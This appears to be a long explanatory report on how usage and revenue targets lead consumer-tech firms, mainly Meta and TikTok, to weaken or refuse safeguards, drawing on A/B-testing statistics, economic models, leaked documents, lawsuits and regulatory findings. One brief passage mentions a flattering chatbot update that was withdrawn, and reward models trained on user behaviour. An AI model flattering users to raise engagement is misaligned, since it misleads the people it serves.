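# How Engagement and Revenue Pressure Weakens Safeguards in Consumer AI Products

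## How usage and revenue targets enter product decisions

Consumer AI products are chatbots and related tools that the public uses directly. They include AI assistants, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companion apps, which firms sell as a friend, partner or character. Like social networks, video games and streaming services before them, these products earn firms more when more people use them and keep using them. Firms also build in safeguards, which are rules, default settings, filters or model behaviours meant to prevent harm to users or others. Examples include age checks, limits on messages from strangers, and a chatbot's refusal to give instructions for self-harm.

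Plenty of safeguards don't reduce usage, and some attract users (few people would keep an email account without a spam filter). Others lower the metrics a firm uses to judge its product, so someone has to choose between the safeguard and the metrics. Erosion means removing, weakening, delaying or refusing a safeguard because it reduces or would reduce usage or revenue. That reason is hard to establish, and doing so requires knowing how usage produces revenue and how a firm decides to release a change.

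### From usage to revenue

Engagement metrics, such as daily users, time spent or messages sent, measure how much people use a product. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, such as a day, a week or a month. How closely these measures track revenue depends on what the firm sells.

Advertising revenue is closely tied to usage because it equals the number of ads shown times the average price of each. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. Yang (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, says Meta showed 10% more ads at an average price 14% higher. Together, these produce an increase of about 25%, nearly all of the revenue growth. Daily users grew by only 3%, to 3.64 billion, so Meta showed roughly 7% more ads per daily user.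 A firm can do that by keeping people on the app for longer or by fitting more ads into the same time.

A subscriber pays the same fee for ten minutes of use a month as for fifty hours, so subscription revenue depends on how many people join and how long they stay. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays 20 months. Cutting the rate to 4% raises the average to 25 months, which increases revenue per subscriber by a quarter. The firm can reduce cancellations by improving the service or by hiding the cancel button.

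In-app purchases fall somewhere between the two. The game or app is free, and the firm sells items, virtual currency or extra features inside it. Players spend most of their time playing, but each session gives them another chance to buy.

AI assistants combine these revenue models. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) calls advertising one pillar of the company's business, alongside consumer subscriptions, business products, and usage-based fees from developers who use its models. Less than 200 days after launch, ads in ChatGPT had reached a revenue rate of $1 billion a year, and they help fund a free tier in a product with more than a billion weekly users. Assistants differ from social feeds in that the firm pays for computing power with every reply. A flat-fee subscriber who chats all day is expensive, so a firm that relies on subscriptions has more reason to want people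 to come back next month than to chat for longer. Advertising gives the firm more reason to want longer conversations, because they have room for more ads.

### From a proposed change to a release

Large consumer firms usually run A/B tests to help settle product questions. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users a changed product and compares their behaviour with that of other users. *Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, 2016) describes the method in three steps: split traffic at random between the existing version and the new one, collect the metrics of interest, and analyse them. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be explained by chance is an effect of the change.

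*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) reports that larger companies start more than 100 A/B test treatments every business day. Most of the ideas fail. The success rates it lists are about a third at Microsoft, 15% at Microsoft's search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% in Airbnb's search team. Because successful changes are rare, a team that finds one that lifts its metric will be reluctant to give it up.

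*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a standard rule at Spotify, the music-streaming company, for turning test results into a recommendation on whether to ship a product change. The rule sorts metrics into four types. Success metrics are the ones the team hopes to raise, and at least one must improve. Guardrail metrics must not get worse by more than a margin the firm sets beforehand, and all of them must pass. Deterioration metrics trigger an alarm if they move the wrong way, and quality metrics are used to check that the experiment ran properly. In the paper's example, the team wants to increase the minutes of music people play, with minutes of podcasts played as the guardrail metric and the share of users whose app crashes as a deterioration metric.

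A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse if a change is to be released, whatever else improves. It does not have to measure harm, so a firm can have strict guardrail metrics and still have weak safeguards. The guardrail in Spotify's example is another engagement metric, meant to keep music from growing at the expense of podcasts.

Guardrail and deterioration metrics also differ in their burden of proof. For a guardrail metric, analysts assume that the change has done as much damage as the firm will tolerate, and the change passes only if the data rule that out. For a deterioration metric, they assume that nothing has got worse, and only evidence of damage stops the release. When a test has too few users, a guardrail metric therefore blocks harmless changes, while a deterioration metric lets harmful ones through. Whether a harmful change is released can thus depend on whether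 the firm treats the relevant measure of harm as a guardrail metric, a deterioration metric, or neither.

Guardrails can also block harmless changes. Suppose a firm adds four independent guardrails and sizes the test so that a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each. The chance of passing all four is only 41%, so the firm must either run larger tests or discard good ideas. *AgentX* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs and judges experiments on recommender systems. The agent blocks a change outright only for severe deterioration, sends moderate warnings to a human reviewer, and merely monitors some other measures. Its guardrails are "composite economic-exchange metrics" instead of single indicators with a veto each. The paper's stated concern, a sensible one from an engineering standpoint, is that strict guardrails would suppress beneficial experiments. But under this design, a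 moderate warning leads to a discussion that also considers the change's gains.

### What a test can detect

*Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) begins with two questions that anyone planning a test has to answer, how long to run it and how many users to include. A rule of thumb gives the number of users, and its arithmetic explains much of what follows.

Let σ² be the variance of the metric, n the number of users in each group, and δ the smallest change the firm wants to be able to detect. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% significance threshold, and with an 80% chance of detecting a real change, δ must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for n gives 15.68σ²/δ², which Kohavi and colleagues round up to 16σ²/δ². For a yes-or-no outcome that happens to a share p of users,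 the variance is p(1−p), so

n ≈ 16p(1−p)/δ² users per group.

Kohavi and colleagues apply the formula to a published test of a web page where 3.7% of visitors took the intended action. Detecting a 10% relative improvement on that rate requires 41,642 visitors per group. The actual test had about 80, and its publisher announced an improvement of 337%, which they do not believe. When a test has so little power, a statistically significant result greatly exaggerates the true effect, and the chance that it points in the wrong direction approaches 50%.

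Now apply the rule to retention and to harm.

| Outcome | Share of users before the change | Change to detect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| User returns | 50% | half a percentage point | 160,000 |
| User suffers a harm | 1 in 1,000 | 10% rise | about 1.6 million |
| User suffers a rarer harm | 1 in 100,000 | 10% rise | about 160 million |

*Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2016) gives the general principle that the number of users an experiment needs grows with the square of the ratio of a metric's standard deviation to its average. That ratio is 1 for a 50% return rate and about 32 for a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

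In a test with 160,000 users per group, enough for the retention question, about 160 people in the unchanged group will suffer the harm. If the change makes the harm 10% more common, about 176 people in the other group will suffer it. Chance alone typically moves the gap between two such groups by about 18, so the firm would detect the rise about one time in seven. If it then releases the change to a billion users, the same 10% increase will harm 100,000 more people.

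The asymmetry is worst when the proposed change is itself a safeguard. A new limit or warning goes through the same test as any other change. The team will probably notice if it lowers retention by half a point, but probably won't notice if it prevents a tenth of the cases of a one-in-a-thousand harm. The team can therefore reject a safeguard without anyone being callous.

Very large firms have less of a statistical excuse for failing to detect rare harms. A firm with a billion users could put 1% of them, or ten million people, in each test group and detect a rise of about 4% in a harm that affects one user in a thousand. But it has to know which users were harmed, which means labelling cases through surveys, complaints, human review or automatic classifiers, and labelling errors increase the number of users it needs. If a classifier catches every real case but also wrongly flags one unharmed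 user in a hundred, detecting a 10% rise takes nearly 18 million users per group instead of 1.6 million.

If a habit takes six months to damage someone's sleep or schooling, a two-week test will miss it, however many users the test includes. A firm can look for slower harms by withholding a change from a small group for a year and comparing that group with users who have the change, but it must wait a year for the answer. An ordinary A/B test also won't detect harm to people outside it, such as someone whose photograph a user turns into a fake nude.

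### Two economic models

When a firm rewards work that is easy to measure, employees may put less effort into work that is hard to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates this with the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher can spend effort on basic skills, which the tests measure, or on curiosity and higher-order thinking, which they do not. If the teacher has to divide one pool of effort between them, a bonus for scores shifts effort toward test preparation because it raises the return on that work alone.

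The school cannot pay for curiosity directly because it has no measure of it. It can only encourage curiosity by cutting the bonus for test scores, which makes test preparation less rewarding. In the extreme case, where the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes and the unmeasured kind is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the measure of test scores is perfectly accurate.

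The same reasoning applies to a product team, with retention in place of test scores and the prevention of rare harms in place of curiosity, but only if two assumptions hold. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly without any incentive; otherwise, employees on a fixed wage would do nothing. They also assume that the two tasks compete for effort. Where doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task helps both, so a firm whose safety work also makes the product better to use has much less of a problem. The paper also offers remedies other than abolishing the bonus. An employer can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or restrict what employees may do instead of paying them to do otherwise. In a technology firm, these remedies would be a safety team that nobody judges on growth and a rule that applies regardless of test results.

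All this assumes that what is easy to measure is worth having. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions that too. It compares an online platform to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been unable to stop eating them and hoped the host would take the bowl away.

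In their model each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and the considered self's preferences count as the real ones. The considered self decides whether to open the app, and gets something out of each item until it has had enough. The impulsive self can keep the session going after that, one item at a time, with probability p at each step. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If v is the average value of an item, W the value of whatever else the user could be doing, and q the chance after each item that the considered self still wants another, then

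expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected benefit to the user = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

Greater moreishness (a higher p) lengthens the session and reduces the user's benefit. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. With no moreishness, the user looks at 10 items and gains 10 units of benefit. If the platform finds content that people want more of on reflection, raising q to 0.95, the session doubles to 20 items and the benefit doubles to 20 units. If it instead finds more compulsive content, raising p to 10/11, the session also doubles to 20 items, but the benefit falls to zero. The platform cannot tell which has happened from session length alone. In the second case, engagement is also at its maximum, because if the content were any more moreish, the user's considered self would stop opening the app. Users who quit abruptly after months of heavy use fit this pattern.

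Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare, and show that it still goes wrong because it infers their preferences from their behaviour. When more compulsive content is also more valuable, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point, then diverge. The model measures welfare by what a user's considered self wants, not the impulsive self. That is a philosophical choice, though most people who have stayed up late scrolling would accept it. Firms often regard retention as a more respectable metric than time spent. In the model, the considered self decides whether to come back, so retention carries information that minutes of use do not. But it shows only that the user expects the visit not to be a net loss, so someone who gains almost nothing comes back as reliably as someone who gains a great deal.

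Goodhart's law states that once people treat a measure as a target, it stops being a good measure. Chatbot firms can build the target into the product by training a reward model, which scores replies, on user behaviour. A/B tests give little protection if users like what is bad for them, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days in 2025.

### Forms of erosion and grades of evidence

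Safeguards erode through removal, weakening, delay or refusal. In a removal, the firm takes away a working safeguard, and users can often see that it has gone. In a weakening, the safeguard stays but does less, because someone has raised the threshold at which a filter acts or made a default optional. Outsiders may or may not notice. In a delay, the firm accepts that it should act but puts it off. In a refusal, the firm never adopts a safeguard that someone proposed. Delays and refusals are almost invisible without internal documents that show who proposed what and when. The public record therefore leans towards firms that have had a leak or a lawsuit, and a firm with no recorded refusals may have refused safeguards without the documents becoming public.

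The sources for these events differ a good deal in strength.

- An allegation in a lawsuit is one side's account. Plaintiffs often quote real internal messages, but they choose the quotations, and no one has yet tested them.
- A leaked document is usually genuine and usually partial. It may record what a firm knew, or only what one researcher thought in a memo that nobody senior read.
- Sworn testimony exposes the witness to a charge of perjury and to cross-examination. Former employees can still be mistaken, or have a grievance.
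- A firm's own admission is strong evidence for facts that embarrass it, and weaker evidence for the reasons it gives.
- A finding by a judge or jury comes after both sides have had their say. It answers the legal question before the court, which may be whether a design was deceptive or a warning inadequate, and need not settle why anyone chose it. Higher courts can also overturn it.

*Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) lists billions of dollars in settlements among the pressures on Meta's profit, and Yang puts the quarter's charge for a settlement with US state attorneys general at $9.89 billion. A sum that large shows that Meta took the cases seriously, but it does not establish whether the allegations are true, because a firm may settle a case it expects to win if losing at trial would cost enough.

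Even an undisputed sequence of events can mislead readers about why a company removed a safeguard. Consumer technology firms always have usage targets, so any decision they make about a safeguard will coincide with one. A company may have removed a filter because it blocked too many innocent messages, failed to stop the harm, or cost too much to run, or because executives objected to it on principle. A rise in usage after the removal does not show that the company removed the filter to increase usage.

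The best evidence that a usage target led a firm to decide against a safeguard is a test result from before the decision showing how much the safeguard reduced usage, together with a message in which the person who decided gives that figure as the reason. The evidence is stronger if the firm kept a comparable safeguard that did not reduce usage. Evidence of intent is not always necessary. If a firm's release rule blocks any change that lowers retention, and a safeguard is blocked under that rule, the metric caused the decision whether or not anyone at the firm weighed the harm.

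## Facebook, Instagram and TikTok: safeguards that cost usage

The public knows more about how Meta weighs safeguards against usage than about how most firms do, because of a leak and a series of lawsuits. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave the *Wall Street Journal* a large collection of internal documents. US school districts later sued Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube over the cost of dealing with pupils' mental-health problems. Their lawyers obtained internal messages and questioned employees under oath. They quote hundreds of the resulting exhibits in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief opposing the companies' request to end the case without a trial.

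The exhibits are mostly company documents and depositions, but the plaintiffs' lawyers selected the quotations. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, a federal judge let one Kentucky district's claims go ahead. In an *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, the same court refused to end a case that state attorneys general brought against Meta. Such rulings mean only that a jury could reasonably side with the plaintiffs.

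### The 2018 ranking change

An algorithm orders the posts in Facebook's News Feed, the scrolling list that users see when they open the app. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, so by his own account he was accepting lower usage for the sake of a safeguard.

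The company also had a business reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from the leaked memos that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Metz reported for CNN that the company drew up its plan quickly that December. Both motives may have been real. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" to users and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

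Facebook put the plan into practice by scoring posts on "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers that depended on the relationship between the people involved. An angry comment could earn as much as a kind one, so before multipliers, ten significant angry comments (300 points) outscored 200 likes (200 points).

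Tests in August 2018 showed that people were spending less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse. Publishers and political parties also adapted to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had gone from half of its output to 80% as a result. Parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their tone, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India.

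Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, proposed several ways to soften the change. The best documented proposal concerned "downstream MSI". When the algorithm ranked a post for one user, it added credit for the comments and shares it predicted from other people further along a chain of reshares. This boosted posts that were likely to start arguments among strangers. Early tests showed that reducing this credit for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook reduced it for those topics in spring 2020.

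In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the work, met Zuckerberg and asked him to extend the change to other topics. In a memo to colleagues afterwards, she wrote that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo was leaked, but it is good evidence of what he told her, because she was at the meeting and was writing for colleagues who had to act on it. Hagey and Horwitz don't say how much MSI Facebook would have lost, but the memo shows that MSI, which Zuckerberg had introduced in the name of well-being, had become a guardrail metric that a safeguard had to pass before launch.

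Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told the *Journal* that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. The company told Fox Business the ranking change was meant to improve people's experience. In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after Stepanov's meeting, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for such sensitive topics.

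### Private accounts for teenagers

Only approved followers can see the posts on a private Instagram account. In autumn 2019 a Meta researcher interviewed users in Los Angeles, and almost all of them thought young and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended making every teenager's account private by default. Because strangers could still reach private accounts, the researcher also proposed limiting tags, mentions and group messages to people the teenager was already connected to.

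Meta asked its growth team how this change would affect usage. In 2020, according to the school districts' brief, the team estimated that Meta would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Another internal estimate was that the change would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions by direct message every day. If both figures are right, it would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions a year for each user lost.

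In April 2020 managers told the researchers that there would be no new defaults, and asked them for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made". The researchers then published an internal note in favour of keeping the existing settings, arguing mainly that new users form good connections with people they don't know and mentioning growth only in passing. An outsider who read only that note would have concluded that usage had little to do with the decision.

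Meta considered the launch again in August 2020. The growth team now forecast a loss of 2.2% of teenage daily users over five years. Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended an immediate launch, and only the growth team recommended against it. Leadership did not launch. The reason given in one internal message was that "the growth impact was too high", and growth concerns were also blamed in another.

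In 2021 Meta introduced a weaker version of the private default, only for new users under 16, who saw a screen offering a public or a private account with private already selected. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, formerly Instagram's head of safety and well-being, testified that this was not a true default. Citing her testimony, the districts claim that Meta knew the screen would produce fewer private accounts than a true default would, and chose it for growth. Meta extended private defaults to existing teenage users at the end of 2024, about five years after the researcher's recommendation.

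This is unusually strong evidence of erosion, because the districts have a forecast from before the decision, a record of which teams wanted what, and messages whose writers gave growth as the reason. The districts don't identify those writers, who may have been describing a decision someone else made. The districts also overstate one figure. They first describe 5.4 million interactions simply as unwanted, but then multiply that number by a year's delay to get 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors".

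Some employees doubted that the safeguard worked. One wrote that the version launched in 2021 had a terrible effect on teenagers' engagement and retention and no detectable benefit on integrity metrics, Meta's measures of abuse on the platform. Growth staff had earlier dismissed the idea as a publicity exercise. They may have been right about the benefit, but Meta could have checked. In a company survey in July 2021, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the past week. At that rate, by the usual rule of thumb, an A/B test would need about 10,700 teenagers per group to detect a 10% relative change, and Instagram could have surveyed that many.

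### Hidden like counts

In 2019 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced a test that would hide the number of likes on posts. Meta's research had linked like counts to negative social comparison, in which people feel worse about themselves after seeing how others are doing. Staff found that the test, which they called Project Daisy, made users "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves", though "significantly" probably refers to statistical significance, not the size of the effect.

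In the test, hiding like counts on Instagram reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. One per cent of Meta's total 2020 revenue would have been about $860 million, and 1% of Instagram's alone would have been much less. Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice" about not quantifying likes, but he was unconvinced that a full release would be positive. After further tests in early 2020, Meta shelved the plan to hide counts by default. In 2021 it added a setting that let users hide the counts, and 0.72% of them turned it on.

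The districts attribute the decision to lost usage and revenue, and they quote an employee who called Daisy "pretty negative to FB metrics". Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that Meta has long maintained that the study's results were inconclusive. The two accounts are compatible, because a firm may well demand better evidence of a benefit when the feature costs it 1% of revenue. After Zuckerberg's review in February 2020, an internal document warned that Instagram would need stronger evidence that Daisy was important. Well-being staff complained that no one could meet the bar for such features, and they regarded Daisy as one of their best-supported changes.

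Meta used optional settings in the same way elsewhere. "Take a Break" prompts users to stop after 20 minutes. The team behind it wanted to test it as a default for new teenage users, but leadership refused. Executives saw such defaults as a "one-way door", because withdrawing a protection looks bad. As an optional setting, Take a Break had an adoption rate of 0.45%. Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, reached 0.26% of Instagram users. Meta announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set Take a Break reminders kept them on, but that figure leaves out everyone who never set one. Meta's own research found that most people never change their defaults, so low adoption does not show that users dislike these tools.

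A Meta technical document shows that the company did have a guardrail metric for safety. It allowed changes to the ranking algorithm to worsen a safety measure by up to 0.1% for users in general and 0.24% for teenagers. The districts call this shocking, and Meta's expert conceded that it was plausible to read the rule as giving teenagers too little protection. The wider margin may also have a statistical reason, since smaller groups give noisier results and a test would need a margin about 2.4 times as wide for a group one-sixth the size. Even so, setting margins this way gives the smaller group less protection.

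### The strike threshold for sex trafficking

The most widely quoted passage in the districts' brief concerns accounts involved in "trafficking of humans for sex". Jayakumar testified that Meta had a "17x" strike policy, under which an account lost access only at its 17th violation. She called this a very high threshold by any measure across the industry. The evidence that the policy existed is good, since both sworn testimony and an internal document support it.

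The evidence that pressure to protect usage caused this is weak. A lower threshold would have been the obvious safeguard, but the districts cite no estimate of how many users Meta would have lost. The internal document attributes the problem to resources and describes the area as "severely under-resourced" given Meta's liability under SESTA-FOSTA, a 2018 US law that exposes websites to lawsuits over sex trafficking. Jayakumar gave a similar account of why Instagram had no specific option for reporting child sexual abuse material in March 2020. When she raised this, colleagues told her that the option would be too much work to build and that Meta would then have to review the reports.

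She also described the strikes differently from the districts, as violations for "prostitution and sexual solicitation", a category that can include adults advertising their own services. Sixteen strikes therefore do not necessarily mean sixteen acts of trafficking, contrary to what the districts imply. The threshold would still have left traffickers on the platform after many warnings. If the documents are right about the reason, the pressure on Meta came from staffing and engineering costs, not an engagement target.

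### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In October 2024 more than a dozen US attorneys general sued TikTok, accusing it of addicting young users and misleading the public about the risks. Kentucky's complaint had about 30 pages of blacked-out material, but the redactions were faulty, and Kentucky Public Radio revealed the hidden text by copying and pasting it. A state judge then sealed the complaint. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) and the Associated Press's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* describe the complaint's contents.

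In March 2023, TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. Users who reached it saw a prompt they could easily bypass. In TikTok's experiment, average daily use among teenagers fell by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes to 107. According to the complaint, the company did not try to make the tool more effective.

TikTok judged the tool by three measures, none of which was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The complaint also alleges that an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the tool on condition that it had minimal effect on the company's core metrics, and that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers cut their use by more than 10%.

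TikTok would have treated the safeguard's success as a problem if it had cut usage by 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. The actual cut was much smaller, so this threshold did not itself weaken the safeguard. According to the school districts' brief, TikTok also rejected a proposal for a limit that users could not bypass, and executives asked how far usage would fall because losing even a few minutes would mean showing fewer ads. Staff also had instructions to release parental-control tools by 23 March 2023, when the chief executive was due to testify before Congress.

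Kentucky's complaint quotes and summarises internal documents, but its claims are allegations. Alex Haurek, a TikTok spokesman, said that it "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He added that TikTok had voluntarily adopted private accounts for users under 16 and default screen-time limits. The average of 107 minutes makes the screen-time limits a weak defence.

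### The European Union's case against TikTok

European regulators can act without proving why a firm chose a design. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable measures against them. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the act, preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached it. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that the endless supply of new videos could put users into "autopilot mode".

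The European Commission issued further preliminary findings in July, on the protection of minors, and on 6 November, on "rabbit holes" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's "For You" feed may keep recommending similar videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image because a user watched some before. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor took effective measures against it.

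These are the regulator's provisional findings, so they carry less weight than a court's judgment. After the February announcement, TikTok may inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. TikTok calls the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

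### The American verdicts and the settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps. It awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a 20-year-old woman who had used the apps since childhood. Meta's share was $4.2 million.

New Mexico won far more in a case about deception and the sexual exploitation of children. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (New Mexico Department of Justice, 2026) describes a trial in two phases. In the first, a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in all. In the second, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, an ongoing harm to the community that a court can order a company to fix. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million for young people's mental health, bringing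 the total to $942 million.

Biedscheid also placed Meta under five years of supervision. Its apps must hide like counts by default, limit how much time users under 18 can spend on them, and send those users no push notifications overnight. He left hard age verification to the legislature. New Mexico's case was about the platforms' dangers and Meta's statements about them, so the state could win without proving why Meta made each design decision.

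The attorneys general's case against Meta went to trial in federal court in California on 18 August. Eight days later the two sides announced a settlement, subject to the court's approval. Meta (2026) reports that it will pay about $18 billion over ten years and that 52 attorneys general are taking part. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) reports a payment of up to $17 billion and 51 attorneys general. The difference may be due to Texas, which is on Meta's list but not on California's.

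Meta will pay $12.7 billion, about 70% of the money, regardless of what other companies do. It will pay the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make matching payments. Half depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. Some of Meta's limits would become stricter at the same time.

| Term for users under 18 | If rivals do not join | If YouTube and TikTok join |
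|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram together | One hour on each app |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Length of both commitments | Five years | Ten years |
| Meta's total payment | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night-time block, so both are much stronger than TikTok's prompt, but neither applies to direct messages. The stricter daily limit is also a smaller change than it sounds, because an hour on each of two apps still adds up to two hours. It would affect teenagers who spend most of their time on one app.

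The guaranteed payments average $1.27 billion a year, about 0.5% of Meta's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Meta lost about twice that share, 1%, in its test of hidden likes. Payments of that size would give a firm that was free to choose little reason to adopt a safeguard that costs 1% of revenue. The settlement, however, requires Meta to hide like counts for teenagers by default, which it had decided not to do in 2020.

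### What the rivals clause implies about competition

Meta might reasonably agree to pay $5.3 billion more if its competitors behave better, particularly since YouTube and TikTok would each have to pay as well. Suppose a limit cuts a teenager's time on Instagram by 30 minutes a day, and the teenager spends 20 of those minutes on TikTok instead. Meta loses 30 minutes in which it could have shown ads, and the teenager gets back only 10. If TikTok has a limit too, less of that time moves there, so the teenager gains more from the same restriction and Meta does not lose its audience to a rival.

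Meta makes this argument itself, saying that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. The company has an interest in saying so, but its employees had said much the same in private. In October 2019 Meta temporarily banned Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and consulted 18 experts, a large majority of whom recommended a ban. Zuckerberg lifted the ban in May 2020, though Instagram would not promote the filters. An internal document on the decision listed competitiveness and growth among the key considerations, because people might go elsewhere. A witness testified that a ban "would have felt like a competitive loss".

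Because of competition, a firm therefore loses more usage when it adopts a safeguard alone, and a rule for the whole industry can reduce that loss. The clause is a weak substitute for such a rule, because the states cannot use it to bind YouTube or TikTok. If either refuses to join, Meta keeps the looser night-time block and some or all of the $5.3 billion. Meta recorded an accounting charge of about $10 billion for the settlement, which is close to the present value of the guaranteed payments alone at 5% interest, so it may not have expected its rivals to join.

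Competition does not explain every decision, either. When Meta hid likes, time spent fell by 0.29%, but the districts quote no evidence that users spent that time on TikTok instead. People may have just checked their posts less often.

### Meta's reply

When the districts' brief became public in November 2025, Meta replied that the plaintiffs relied on cherry-picked quotations and misinformed opinions, and that the full record would show years of work to protect teenagers. The charge of cherry-picking has some force against the sarcastic chat messages the districts quote, but less against the growth team's forecasts or the list of teams that recommended a launch, because the company prepared those to inform the decision.

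Meta also points to Teen Accounts, which it launched in 2024 with automatic protections, including private accounts and restrictions on messages from strangers. Its researchers had recommended these protections in 2019, so Meta could have acted earlier. After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, a hostile commentary, cites a 2025 test by the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy. They examined 47 of 53 safety features and found that 64% were easy to get around or no longer available. The protections also depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers, and according to an internal Meta document, at least 30% to 40% of teenagers had registered as adults.

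### Safeguards that raise long-run use

Some limits on engagement are good for business in the long run. Internal documents in the districts' brief show that half of Facebook's daily users on Android phones opened the app by tapping a notification, so sending fewer risked reducing usage. Meta's analytics team tested this and described the results in *Notifications: why less is more* (2022). People who received only a few, more relevant notifications visited Facebook less at first, so an A/B test of ordinary length would have led Meta to reject the change. But the loss shrank over the following months, and after about a year they were using the app more than the comparison group and were more satisfied with it.

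In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in feeds, using published results and a workshop with experts from companies and universities. They found strong evidence that ranking posts by predicted engagement increases retention. They also concluded that platforms can increase retention further by adding other signals, such as measures of post quality or surveys that ask people whether they want to see a particular item. A Meta employee quoted in the districts' brief complained that such survey measures did not compete on equal terms with behavioural ones like the number of sessions.

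This is good evidence that engagement is an incomplete guide even to a firm's own interests. It is consistent with the 2018 ranking change, which reduced time spent but mostly increased the number of daily users. It is weaker evidence about well-being. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking can reduce unpleasant experiences such as harassment, but seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. Firms are also more likely to publish a finding that a safeguard benefited them than a finding that it lost them users.

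Some of the safeguards that Meta turned down would have reduced usage even in the long run. The growth team's five-year forecast for private accounts still showed a loss of 2.2% of teenage daily users. A network that introduces strangers to one another may permanently lose some users when it stops doing so for children. A company will adopt such safeguards only if it accepts the loss or someone else requires them.

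## Loot boxes in video games and the attempts to regulate them

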